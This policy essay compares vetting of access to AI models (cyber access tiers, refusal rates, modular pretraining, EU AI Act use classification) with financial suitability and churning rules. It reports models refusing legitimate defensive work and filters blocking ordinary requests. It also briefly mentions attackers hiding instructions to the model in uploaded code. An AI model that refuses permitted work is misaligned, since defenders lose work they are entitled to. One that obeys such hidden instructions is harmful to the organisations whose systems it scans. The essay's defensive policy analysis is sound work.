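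But automation doesn't explain the worst mistakes. Software can compare an applicant's age with their claimed experience more reliably than a tired supervisor can, but Robinhood's process either didn't make the comparison or didn't act on the result. Donachie reports in *FINRA Firms Should Look Out for Red Flags in Options Trading Applications* that FINRA has since told firms to look for similar red flags, such as a 21-year-old who claims a decade of options trading or an applicant who ticks every investment goal on the form. FINRA also began an industry-wide review of options accounts in August 2021 and finished it four years later, after taking four formal enforcement actions.

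The Massachusetts case took more than three years. Robinhood sued in 2021 to stop it, but the state's highest court upheld the conduct rule behind the case in August 2023 and let it proceed, as InvestmentNews reported. In January 2024 Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million and overhaul its practices, according to Insurance Journal's *Robinhood Settles Massachusetts Regulators’ Trading Case for $7.5 Million* (2024). The settlement also covered a 2021 data breach. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings about options approvals.

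### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works much like options approval, with types of security work in place of types of trade. Anthropic sets these terms for each tier:

| Tier | Work it permits | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building ways to detect attacks, checking and ranking reported flaws | No default limit for an organisation; an individual's access covers only that person | Two days |
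| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, imitating real attackers, writing attack tools and exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though high demand is making reviews slower |
| Specialized Access | Authorised break-in tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards. A bank's security testers who are approved to write exploits still face the same biology filters as everyone else, much as approving a brokerage customer to trade options doesn't make other risky products suitable for them.

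The user limits resemble the dollar limits that brokers may put on options trades. They restrict how much harm one mistaken approval can do, because each additional user might misuse the access or lose control of an account. Anthropic enforces the limits strictly in its developer console. Administrators count towards the total, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses the programme's access in every workspace until its user count is back within the limit.

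Anthropic also advises organisations to give each team only the access it needs. An energy company might give Red Team Access to most of its testers, Specialized Access to the few whose tests fail at that tier, and Defense Access to the rest of its security staff. Everyone else would get ordinary models. This is good advice, but customers on Anthropic's Team plan can't follow it. Defense Access on that plan applies to every user, so a clinic that gets it for its security manager also gives it to its receptionist.

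The top tier is for organisations that can't do their work with the tier below. Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a power grid isn't enough to qualify for the top tier. Applicants have to list what they can't do with Red Team Access and show that they have permission to test critical infrastructure. A broker never asks a customer to prove that a safer investment wouldn't meet their needs, although Regulation Best Interest comes close by requiring the broker to consider alternatives.

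Anthropic sets no target time for reviewing these applications because the US government takes part in the review. Officials may know things Anthropic can't easily find out, such as whether a contractor really works on a country's interbank payment system. But their involvement delays urgent work, and a foreign bank may not want to describe its weakest systems to American officials. Having the government approve lists of customers itself would be a larger step.

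### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI introduced its current tiers on 10 August 2026, when many defenders were finding that frontier models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the three-level access scheme that these tiers replaced.

OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders. At launch, this tier gave them GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red, which is for authorised vulnerability research and security testing, gave customers the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber.

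To compare the tiers, OpenAI wrote a set of requests for advanced offensive techniques, such as bypassing a login, gaining administrator rights or combining several flaws into one attack, and measured how often each model responded. Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with its usual filters and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red completed 95.0 per cent. The previous specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3 per cent, and approved researchers had complained about its refusals.

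OpenAI was measuring refusals rather than skill, so a completion rate of 95.0 per cent doesn't mean that the model succeeds in 95 per cent of attacks. The test consisted of high-risk requests, whereas most Blue customers want to review code or analyse malware, so Blue's rate of 2.0 per cent doesn't show that it refuses nearly everything a defender asks for. The rates also can't show whether a model refuses the right people.

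The figures show that a request can fail because OpenAI's filters block it or because the model's own training leads it to decline. Blue removes the filters, but the rate barely changes because Sol still refuses almost all of these requests by itself. The benefit of Blue must come from more ordinary work that the filters were blocking by mistake.

The model refuses Red customers far less often. If the extortionist gets into that tier, it will refuse only about one in twenty of his requests of this kind, so OpenAI relies heavily on vetting him properly and on noticing what he does afterwards. A provider shouldn't aim for the highest completion rate in every tier, even though customers will complain about refusals and it may lose business as a result. The right rate for a tier depends on how carefully the provider has chosen the customers in it.

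### How to build a tier

The easiest way to create a tier is to relax the safety classifiers for approved accounts, as Blue does. The provider doesn't have to train anything new and can reverse the change at once. But every customer uses a model with the same underlying abilities, so anyone who gets past the classifiers has the same access as approved customers without applying.

A provider can instead train a separate model for the higher tier. This costs more, since the provider has to train, test and run a second model alongside the general one, and the second model may not be better at everything. One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitBench, measures one of the most dangerous tasks, turning a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. In the standard version, which allows 300 steps, the lower-tier model, Sol under Daybreak Blue, did best and used fewer tokens (the units of text that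 a model processes). The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 steps. OpenAI's tiers differ more in which requests the models refuse than in how capable the models are.

A stronger separation would require a general model that had never learned the dangerous material. The developer could, for example, train one model on data with all virology papers removed and a second with them included. This method, called data filtering, is robust because a customer can't easily extract knowledge that the model doesn't have. But each combination of abilities needs its own training run, and a single frontier run is already extremely expensive.

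Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way of getting most of this benefit from one run. They call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), and it works as follows:

1. The developer sorts the training data into general text and several sensitive subjects, such as virology and nuclear physics.
2. It adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. The rest of the network is the core.
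3. When the model trains on general text, the training adjusts the core. Now and then it also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
4. When the model trains on virology, both the core and the virology module process the text. The training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time, which was half the time in the main experiment. Most of what is specific to virology therefore collects in the module.
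5. When a customer uses the finished model, the provider switches on the modules that the customer may have and leaves the others off.

A model with four modules can offer 16 combinations of abilities. The main experiment compared five such combinations. GRAM needed the same training computation as one ordinary run, while data filtering needed five times as much. GRAM also made the layers it modified at most 10 per cent larger when the model was in use.

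Roland and colleagues scored each model against an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a subject means that the model predicts text about that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. In a small experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on a topic with its module on and 0.61 on another topic with its module off. Data filtering scored 0.99 and 0.65. GRAM had a clearer advantage in a later test on scientific papers and code, where the researchers labelled only half the data. It scored 0.60 on the switched-off subjects, compared with 0.85 for data filtering, which had let the unlabelled papers through.

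A model that scores 0.6 still has considerable ability to predict text on the missing subject, though much of that probably reflects general language ability, which helps a small model predict text on any subject. The researchers found that the gap widened as models grew, which is encouraging, but their largest model had 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and they trained it only once. They haven't shown that the method works at frontier scale, or that it still works after the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. When they tested whether an attacker could restore a missing subject with a modest amount of further training, GRAM resisted about as well as data filtering did. With either method, an attacker with more data or computing power could probably recover part of the subject.

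The biggest difficulty in applying GRAM to cybersecurity is that it separates knowledge by subject, and finding software flaws isn't really a separate subject. The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, while ordinary code stayed in the core. A good programmer who has never read a paper on hacking can still spot a missing safety check. If a developer moved all skill at finding flaws into a restricted module, the general model would be much less useful to programmers. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind can cleanly separate abilities that overlap so much. The approach looks more promising for knowledge about dangerous pathogens, which most customers never need.

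### Who should define the tiers

OpenAI and Anthropic each designed their own tiers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, design them instead. It builds on earlier proposals, including Shevlane's structured access, in which a developer keeps a model on its own systems so that it can monitor customers and cut off their access.

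One proposed model has three tiers. Systems for learning would have deliberately limited abilities and be open to anyone, even anonymously. Systems for research and development would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as abilities increase. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, with full records of their use. An evaluator would score each system on its abilities, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest score would decide the tier, so a company couldn't move a dangerous system to a lower tier by calling it educational.

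Taking the highest score may be too cautious. If the clinic's agent booked appointments for weeks without anyone approving each step, Toh and Jain would treat that much autonomy as a reason to move it towards the frontier tier, even if the underlying model were modest. Many ordinary business tools could end up there. The proposal also gives far more detail on classifying systems than on assessing people. It requires "legitimate need" and "organizational responsibility" for frontier access but doesn't explain how to tell an honest security firm from a fraudulent one.

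Options trading divides the work more practically. The regulator sets the approval procedure and the minimum information firms must ask for, each firm decides which customers to approve, and examiners can check those decisions later. An AI regulator could define what each tier permits, so that approval for penetration testing means the same thing at every provider. The provider would still judge applicants, because it has their documents and can ask them questions.

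### Applicants who try again

Even a good screening process admits some malicious applicants and rejects some legitimate ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a tier and 50 of them are malicious. If the provider's screening catches 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the other 9,950, it admits 5 malicious applicants and rejects about 498 legitimate ones.

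The provider has rejected about 11 honest applicants for every malicious one because honest applicants are so much more common, so a rejection by itself is weak evidence against anybody. Suppose stricter screening caught 98 per cent of malicious applicants but wrongly rejected 20 per cent of honest ones. The provider would then admit only 1 malicious applicant but reject 1,990 honest ones. Compared with the current screening, this would keep out 4 more malicious applicants but deny access to nearly 1,500 more defenders. That would be hard to justify for malware analysis but might be reasonable for tests of a power grid, which is a good argument for tiers with different standards.

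Suppose that all applicants may apply three times and that each result is independent of the others. The chance of catching a malicious applicant every time is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. The other 27 per cent, about 14 of the 50, eventually get in. Only about 1 of the 9,950 honest applicants would fail all three times. A ban on reapplying would keep out 9 more malicious applicants but would also shut out nearly 500 more legitimate ones.

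If Anthropic met its target times and its seven-day wait for reapplying ran from each decision, a third decision could come within three weeks of the first application for Defense Access and in about eight weeks for Red Team Access. This is far better than at Robinhood, which approved some customers minutes after rejecting them, and it would frustrate someone changing one answer at a time. It wouldn't stop a patient criminal, who could apply for Defense Access about 40 times in a year. If the results were independent, 49 of the 50 would get in.

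In practice, though, the results wouldn't be independent, and the answer depends heavily on how they were related. Suppose the 5 malicious applicants who got in the first time had excellent forged papers and the other 45 had bad ones. If the 45 sent the same papers again, the same checks would catch them, and the total would stay at 5 however often they tried.

Applicants can also learn from a rejection which documents to improve. Suppose the screening therefore catches 90 per cent of malicious applicants on the first attempt, 70 per cent of those who try a second time and 50 per cent of those who try a third. About 34 of the 50 would get in by the third attempt. Kolta got his customers' purchases through in much the same way.

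The provider can influence which of these cases it faces. Judging each application without looking at earlier ones gives the learner an advantage. If the provider keeps earlier applications, it could let people correct simple errors but send any change to an important fact to a second reviewer, who would ask for proof from an outside source. Honest applicants could still try again, but a liar would have to forge something harder each time.

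A suitability assessment doesn't help if a rejected applicant gets access from another company. Someone whom Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI the next day, and unless providers share information about rejections, OpenAI will treat the application as a first attempt. Sharing every rejection would be unfair when most rejected applicants are honest, so providers might share only confirmed cases of forged documents and stolen identities.

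## Vetting particular uses and products built on a model

An access tier determines what a model will do for a customer, but doesn't control how the customer uses the results. Suppose a provider approves the six-person security firm for offensive work, and the firm uses the model to run a website where anyone can pay to have a network tested. The extortionist could then get the model's help by paying the firm, without having to forge an application to the provider.

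An honest customer can also choose a bad use. A hospital can have an ordinary model rank emergency patients without needing a special access tier, and a safety classifier isn't meant to block requests to sort symptoms by urgency. Checking the hospital's identity again wouldn't help, so somebody has to assess the use itself.

### Target markets for investments

Since January 2018, EU firms have had to decide what kind of customer an investment is for before they sell it. This requirement of MiFID II, known as product governance, comes before the suitability or appropriateness test and doesn't replace it. It divides the work between the manufacturer, which creates the investment, and the distributor, which offers, recommends or sells it.

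The manufacturer describes a target market. ESMA's *Guidelines on MiFID II product governance requirements* (2023) list five things the description must cover: the type of client, their knowledge and experience, ability to bear losses, risk tolerance, and objectives and needs. For the leveraged fund, the manufacturer might specify experienced traders who understand the daily reset, can afford to lose everything they put in, want to speculate and will sell within a day or two. The manufacturer must also consider whom the fund would not suit, which ESMA calls the negative target market. This group includes anyone who wants stable capital, like the retiree.

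Manufacturers seldom meet the people who buy their products, so they may describe the intended buyers from theory and from experience with similar products. The distributor makes that description more concrete. If the manufacturer asks for "advanced" investors, the distributor has to decide which of its clients are advanced. ESMA lets distributors adopt the description unchanged only after comparing it with their own clientele. If a manufacturer isn't subject to the EU rules and a distributor can't get enough information from it about a product, the distributor shouldn't sell that product.

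A distributor may sell to clients who fall in neither market if it has a good reason and records it. It should rarely sell to someone in the negative market, and when it does, it must tell both the client and the manufacturer. Distributors have more freedom when they advise on a whole portfolio, since a risky product may balance the rest. But ESMA doesn't accept that as an excuse for selling to someone without the required knowledge.

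Distributors also report their sales to the manufacturer, usually as totals. If half the buyers of the leveraged fund were retirees, the manufacturer would learn that it had chosen the wrong distributors or described the fund badly. When several firms stand between the manufacturer and the client, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2017) gives ultimate responsibility for the distributor's duties to the firm that deals with the client.

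The system is weakest where firms sell without advice. A trading platform that runs only the appropriateness test usually collects too little information to check a client against all the target market criteria. ESMA suggests that such a firm might leave a complex product out of its range, or show it only to clients who ask for it by name.

### Target markets for models

In the clinic's case, the model provider manufactures the model. The health software company distributes the model and also manufactures the agent. Similarly, ESMA's view is that a firm that changes an investment product before reselling it probably has to meet the manufacturer's duties as well as the distributor's.

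A provider would need different categories from ESMA's five. It could state which tasks it has tested the model on, what its users must know, who checks the output and who is harmed if it is wrong. The software company would then narrow this down for the agent, for example to clinics whose patients write in English. Clinics that let the agent answer urgent messages without a nurse would be in the negative market.

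The duty to report back to the manufacturer may be the most valuable part to borrow. A software company that discovered the problem with Portuguese would have to tell the provider, which could warn every other company building medical tools on the same model.

A fund has a handful of sensible uses, but a general-purpose model has thousands. A full list from the provider would be either too long to finish or too vague to apply. The provider could more easily name the uses it prohibits and those serious enough to require an application, and leave the rest to the builder's judgment.

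### Security work for other people

Anthropic already reviews uses separately from customers in its Cyber Verification Program. Approval for a tier covers internal use, which means security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus bug hunting that it does independently. Work for customers is external use, and Anthropic requires a separate application for each service or product. It sorts these by how close the customer gets to the model:

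| Offering | What the customer can do | October 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work from the firm's staff, who operate the model | Open | Open |
| Constrained product | Use a tool built on the model, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Closed, but firms could register interest | Open for Defense Access, if Anthropic can retain the data |
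| Unconstrained product | Use any other product, such as one that lets customers prompt the model | Closed, but firms could register interest | Closed |

A firm that wants to offer a managed service tells Anthropic how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. For a constrained product, the firm explains what the product does, who uses it and how they interact with it. In both cases, the firm names a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the application. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, and it can remove a firm that serves customers without approval. Anthropic's published list of application details doesn't include how the firm will check its own customers, though the partner agreement that firms must accept may cover this.

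Anthropic comes closest to explaining the distinction in its list of reasons for refusing access. One is the risk that "capabilities are passed on or repurposed", which it considers higher when an organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The same risk would explain why it opened managed services first. If the extortionist hires the security firm to test a bank, one of the firm's employees can ask to see the bank's permission before typing any requests. If the firm sold him an unconstrained product, he would type the requests himself, and the firm would in effect be giving him its own tier of access.

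A constrained product is safer only if the constraint holds. A scanner that only reports flaws would still help a thief who uploaded a bank's stolen code. The thief might also hide instructions to the model in the code, which the model has to read. Anthropic therefore had good reason to start with the defensive tier and insist on keeping the data.

### Why OpenAI stopped reviewing every application

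OpenAI once reviewed nearly everything that developers built on its models. When it released GPT-3, then its leading language model, through a private test in June 2020, developers had to join a waiting list. Those admitted needed further approval before launching an application to the public, and they described what it did, who would use it and how they would prevent abuse. OpenAI was particularly wary of open-ended chatbots and tools that posted to social media automatically.

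In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list, crediting its progress on safeguards. In March 2023 it announced that it had also dropped the review before launch, which it said better automated monitoring had made possible. Reviewing each application by hand would have been very hard to sustain anyway, with so many developers about to arrive.

Monitoring is a reasonable substitute for vetting when the text itself shows the abuse, as it often does with spam. It works much less well for a triage tool, because the requests look like ordinary medical notes and the harm happens in a waiting room that the provider can't see.

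Microsoft limited its reviews to a few sensitive services, under rules it calls Limited Access. In June 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply for access to its facial recognition, and gave existing customers a year to apply. Applicants had to choose from a list of permitted uses. Microsoft also withdrew features intended to infer a person's emotions from their face. It requires customers who make synthetic copies of a voice to provide a recorded statement of consent from the speaker.

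Microsoft also required customers at first to apply to use OpenAI's models through its cloud. It later dropped that requirement for ordinary use but kept it for customers who wanted weaker content filters. In 2025 facial identification and custom voices were still under Limited Access. Both companies dropped their reviews for general-purpose models and kept them longest for narrow services with obvious dangers. A legal duty to vet uses would be easiest to carry out for those narrow services.

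### Uses where nobody means any harm

When a model is used for medical advice, hiring, credit or services for children, the danger is that it is poorly suited to the task and nobody notices, rather than that a malicious user gets access.

People who ask for medical advice usually can't judge the answer. A patient alone at home may take a wrong dose that a doctor might catch. The provider therefore needs to know who will act on the output and whether they could recognise a mistake.

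Employers can't easily tell from experience that a hiring tool is bad, because they never see how the applicants they rejected would have performed. Lenders have the same problem, since they never learn who would have repaid a loan they refused. Both therefore have to test a tool before relying on it. A lender may also have a legal duty to tell applicants why it turned them down, so a model whose stated reasons aren't its real ones would be unsuitable even if its predictions were good.

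Adults buy services for children to use, so a company that sells a homework tutor for nine-year-olds learns little from testing it with adults. It should test the tutor with questions that children actually ask, and decide beforehand what will happen if a child writes that someone is hurting them at home.

A small change in use can matter more than a change of model. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a system that marks employees' quizzes in voluntary training. The Commission considers the system high-risk if the results affect promotion or continued employment, but not if only the employee receives the feedback. A provider that had approved "staff training" would have approved both uses.

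AI companies mostly handle such uses through their terms. The usage policy that Anthropic put into effect in September 2025 required businesses offering consumers advice in fields such as health, law and finance to have a qualified professional review the output and to disclose that they use AI. These conditions are sensible, but a business can accept them without anyone checking that it has hired the professional.

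### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates uses more directly. A system is high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. A system is also high-risk if its intended purpose falls within Annex III, a list that includes employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. The list also covers emergency triage. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission's draft guidelines expressly include systems that prioritise patients in an emergency department and exclude tools that manage medical appointments.

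Booking appointments wouldn't make the clinic's agent high-risk, but deciding how soon someone should read a message about chest pain arguably would, although the clinic isn't an emergency department.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, test and document it, write instructions for use and design it so that people can oversee it. The user organisation has to follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system and tell people when it uses AI in decisions that affect them. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because it doesn't change what the system is for. These duties therefore still apply when a nurse approves each ranking, even though the approval reduces the danger.

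Lawyers disagree about who sets the purpose of a general-purpose system. DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user does, since the user decides what to ask of it. But the Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, judging by its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the system screening job applicants. The Commission's reading follows the Act's definition more closely, but its guidelines won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

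If the provider excludes hospital triage and a hospital uses the system for triage anyway, the hospital takes on the provider's obligations. This is a strong deterrent, but it leaves an organisation to meet those obligations without the model's test results or the engineers to interpret them. Providers can also avoid assessing difficult uses by forbidding them. A suitability duty could improve on this by requiring a provider that knows of a forbidden use to assess it or stop it.

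The high-risk obligations do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed those for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Either date could apply to a triage system. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, quotes the Commission's view that such systems may be medical devices, in which case the product rules would apply if the device needs an outside assessor. The Commission plans to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

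### A university that vets its own members

Much of this work falls to the customer, because a provider can't review each project inside a large organisation. Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, tried doing such reviews itself. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes a six-month pilot in which 300 students and staff used AI models from several companies through a single gateway. The gateway is software that checks each user's permissions and budget before passing a request on.

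Most models were open to everyone in the pilot, but others stayed hidden until a user applied. One of these was Claude Sonnet 4, which was expensive, ran only in the United States and came with little information about its training data. Applicants stated what they wanted the model for and acknowledged the privacy risks. If the technical team agreed, it added them to a list that the gateway enforced, so even a skilled student couldn't get around the decision.

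The team asked for more from people who wanted to connect their own software to a model. These applicants had to show that they had first tried a model on their own computer, describe the project, estimate their usage and, if they were students, get a supervisor's approval. The requests ranged from well-planned theses to "please unlock GPT-5" with no plan. The team usually approved good requests within one or two working days and refused some of the rest. Each approved project got its own access key with a spending limit.

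Huijts and Suilen found that having to apply made people explain why they needed a powerful model. They also admit that reviewers applied inconsistent thresholds and left little audit trail beyond their emails. They recommend standard forms, written criteria and a designated AI officer. They were assessing a system they had built. The pilot also mainly controlled cost and privacy, so it shows little about whether a university would catch someone planning harm. But a supervisor knows whether a thesis exists, which a provider would struggle to verify. A provider could let a university approve routine projects if the university kept written reasons that the provider could inspect.

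### A triage assistant, from application to approval

Suppose a hospital applies to use an assistant that the health software company has built on a frontier model. The hospital describes the use as "AI support for triage". That could mean anything from tidying notes to deciding who sees a doctor first, so the reviewer asks what happens to patients after they arrive.

A nurse will enter the patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure, and the assistant will suggest one of five levels of urgency, but the nurse makes the decision. The assistant won't diagnose anyone or send anyone home. The department sees 200 adults a day, of whom 20 need urgent care, and one patient in five doesn't speak the hospital's main language. It also treats children.

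The software company has tested the assistant on the hospital's past adult cases, whose outcomes are known. Nurses had underrated 10 per cent of the urgent patients, or 2 a day, while the assistant underrated 5 per cent, or 1 a day. The reviewer asks for the results by language. The nurses had underrated 10 per cent of urgent patients whether or not they spoke the main language. The assistant underrated 2.5 per cent of those who spoke it and 15 per cent of those who didn't, so it is worse than the nurses for the 40 of the 200 patients who don't speak the main language.

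The benefit for the other 160 patients depends on how the nurses use the assistant. Sixteen of them are urgent, and the nurses miss 1.6 a day, or eight every five days. Suppose each nurse chooses a level before seeing the assistant's, and a senior nurse correctly settles any disagreement. The department then misses an urgent patient only when the nurse and the assistant both do. If their mistakes were independent, that would happen to 0.25 per cent of the 16, or one patient every 25 days. They won't be independent, because both rely on the same notes. If half of the assistant's misses were also the nurse's, the department would miss one urgent patient every five days, compared with eight for the nurses alone.

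The assistant also wrongly rates 10 per cent of the 144 non-urgent patients as urgent. Moving all of those patients to the front would add about 14 people to a queue of 16 and delay those who can't wait. Asking the senior nurse to settle disagreements avoids this, but requires about 16 decisions a day.

The reviewer could reasonably approve the assistant on these conditions:

- The department uses it only for adults who speak the main language. Everyone else goes through the usual procedure.
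- The nurse records a level before the assistant's suggestion appears, and a senior nurse settles disagreements.
- For the first six weeks the software hides its suggestions from the nurses, so that the hospital can check the results on current patients. It then starts with one shift.
- The hospital keeps enough nurses to run triage without the assistant.
- Every month the hospital reports missed urgent patients and any use outside the approved group to the software company, which passes the totals on to the model provider.
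- If the software company changes the underlying model, the hospital stops using the assistant until the new version passes the same tests.

The reviewer should refuse the application, or withdraw the approval, on learning any of these facts:

- The hospital plans to pay for the assistant by cutting triage nurses.
- Nurses wait for the suggestion, or change their own rating to match it.
- No senior nurse works at night.
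- The past cases came from another hospital with different patients, or the software company had already used them to improve the assistant.
- During the six weeks, the assistant misses more urgent patients than the nurses do in any sizeable group.
- The model provider excludes emergency medicine from its target market and hasn't agreed to an exception.

New facts could also justify widening the approval. If the software company fixed the language problem and a new test showed that the assistant missed fewer of those patients than the nurses do, the hospital would have a good case for including them. It would need a separate test for children, because a pulse that is normal in a baby can be a warning sign in an adult.

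## Monitoring use after approval

A customer can meet every condition when it is approved and gradually stop meeting them over the following months, even if no single request looks wrong. Similarly, a series of trades can be unsuitable even when each trade looks suitable on its own, a problem FINRA addresses through quantitative suitability.

### Churning and how to measure it

Brokers who earn a commission on every trade are tempted to recommend too many trades. FINRA calls trading excessive when it generates commissions for the broker but isn't in the customer's best interest. To prove churning, which is a form of fraud, FINRA must show that the broker controlled the account, traded excessively, and either intended to defraud the customer or recklessly disregarded her interests.

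A quantitative suitability claim can now succeed without proof of the broker's intent or control over the account. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) argued for dropping the control requirement partly because it in effect made customers admit that they couldn't judge the advice they received.

Regulators rely mainly on two ratios. The turnover rate is a year's purchases divided by the account's average equity, which is its value minus any borrowed money. The cost-to-equity ratio is a year's commissions and other costs divided by average equity. Suppose the retiree's account has an average equity of $100,000. Over a year, her broker has her buy $600,000 of shares, selling earlier ones to pay for them, and she pays $20,000 in costs.

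- Turnover rate: $600,000 ÷ $100,000 = 6
- Cost-to-equity ratio: $20,000 ÷ $100,000 = 20 per cent

Her investments would have to gain 20 per cent for her to break even. The costs come to about 3.3 cents per dollar of shares she bought. If they were a tenth of a cent per dollar, the same purchases would cost her $600, or 0.6 per cent of her equity, but the turnover rate would still be 6. The cost ratio measures what the trading costs her relative to her equity, while turnover measures only how much trading there is.

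According to FINRA, a turnover rate of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20 per cent generally indicates excessive trading, but neither figure is conclusive. For customers with conservative goals, a turnover rate as low as 2.10 or a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7 per cent has supported a finding of excessive trading. In another case, a turnover rate of 9.6 was not excessive because the customers wanted to speculate and could afford to lose money.

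Some lawyers who represent investors think the 20 per cent figure is far too high. Andrew Stoltman, writing to FINRA for their association, PIABA, noted that the S&P 500 share index has historically returned just under 10 per cent a year. A cost ratio approaching 10 per cent would therefore use up nearly everything an ordinary investor could expect to earn.

### Twenty accounts at Reid & Rudiger

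In May 2026, FINRA's enforcement staff still described churning as a recurring problem (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The following month, FINRA settled a case against Reid & Rudiger, a New York brokerage with nine brokers. FINRA's *Order Accepting Offer of Settlement* (2026) covers trading in 20 accounts between February 2018 and October 2023.

The firm's two founders, Clifford Reid and Edward Rudiger, called customers with research on large, well-known companies and recommended buying large amounts of their shares, often with borrowed money. They usually called again one to three months later and recommended selling those shares to buy others. They generally charged 2 to 4 per cent on the sale and again on the purchase, and nearly always added $99 per trade.

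Turnover rates in the 20 accounts ran from 6.92 to 17.33, and cost-to-equity ratios from 34.85 to 111.59 per cent. The customers paid nearly $2.2 million in costs and lost over $2.7 million. In one account the shares Rudiger recommended rose in value overall, but the costs exceeded the gains. Many of the customers had said they wanted to speculate. FINRA answered that they had accepted investment risk, but not a strategy whose costs made a profit virtually impossible.

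A supervisor at the firm had to approve each trade beforehand, and the chief compliance officer reviewed the trades again daily and monthly. In nearly six years, these reviews never identified excessive trading. One supervisor, Marc Harrison, looked at commissions only to make sure that a sale and the purchase it funded cost no more than 5 per cent together. A swap at 5 per cent would pass this check, but swapping a whole portfolio six times in a year at that rate would cost about 30 per cent of its value.

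FINRA's examiners had warned the firm in March 2018 that its reviews wouldn't reveal problem patterns "over time", and had listed 15 suspicious accounts. Rudiger was the broker for at least seven of them and kept trading those seven excessively. The company that processed the firm's trades offered exception reports, which list accounts with high ratios, but the firm never obtained them. FINRA expelled the firm, barred both founders, and suspended the two supervisors from supervisory roles for three months. None of them admitted or denied the findings.

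### What a provider could count

The supervisors were looking at the right trades, but one at a time, so they missed patterns across them. An AI provider that screens each request separately has the same problem, however good its safety classifiers are. The provider could look at how much a customer does, in what order, and how well this matches the customer's declared purpose.

The number of requests is a poor measure, because an agent may send thousands while testing one machine. A measure closer to the turnover rate would divide the customer's activity by the amount its work requires. Suppose the six-person security firm tells the provider it tests ten clients a year with about 50 machines each, or 500 in all. If the provider sees attacks on 2,000 machines in the firm's use of the model, the ratio is 4. The provider should then ask the firm why, since it may have won a large contract or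 somebody may be attacking machines without permission.

The order of requests can also reveal a purpose, though perhaps late. Suppose the extortionist has got into Red Team Access. He asks what software a hospital's login page runs, then about known flaws in it, then for code to test one, then for a way to gain administrator rights. An honest tester might ask for the same things in the same order, but would then write a report, whereas the extortionist wants to delete the backups. A monitor that waited for that last step might still prevent the worst damage, but the extortionist would already be inside the hospital's systems.

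A provider may notice before any attack that a customer's requests don't match the declared purpose. If a security firm said it tests clinics' systems but its requests concern a bank's payment system, the provider can ask to see the bank's permission at that point. This is the closest equivalent to FINRA's method of judging a series of trades against the customer's investment profile. It works only if the customer declared a specific purpose.

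Cumulative checks matter for well-meaning customers too. Suppose the clinic's nurse has eight hours a day to check what the agent does. Checking how it sorts messages takes her four hours, appointments take two and repeat prescriptions three. She could check any two, but all three need nine hours. She will probably start approving things without reading them, even though each addition looked reasonable when the software company proposed it.

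### Why AI has no equivalent of a turnover rate of 6

The limit in the nurse's case is obvious because nobody can do nine hours of checking in eight hours. Most AI uses have no such natural limit, and neither regulators nor providers have agreed on one.

A regulator can judge trading costs because costs and gains are both measured in dollars and market returns show roughly what an account could have earned. The harm from requests to a model has no common unit, since a single answer may be enough for an attack while a thousand requests to repair software may be harmless.

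FINRA's figures are also based on decades of decided cases. In 1980, a federal appeals court treated a turnover rate of 6 as a sign of excessive trading, and later decisions applied the figure to both cautious customers and wealthy speculators. AI has no comparable body of published decisions establishing what customers were actually doing. Normal use also changes too quickly for old figures to stay useful, because a customer who replaces a chatbot with an agent may suddenly make many times more requests for legitimate reasons.

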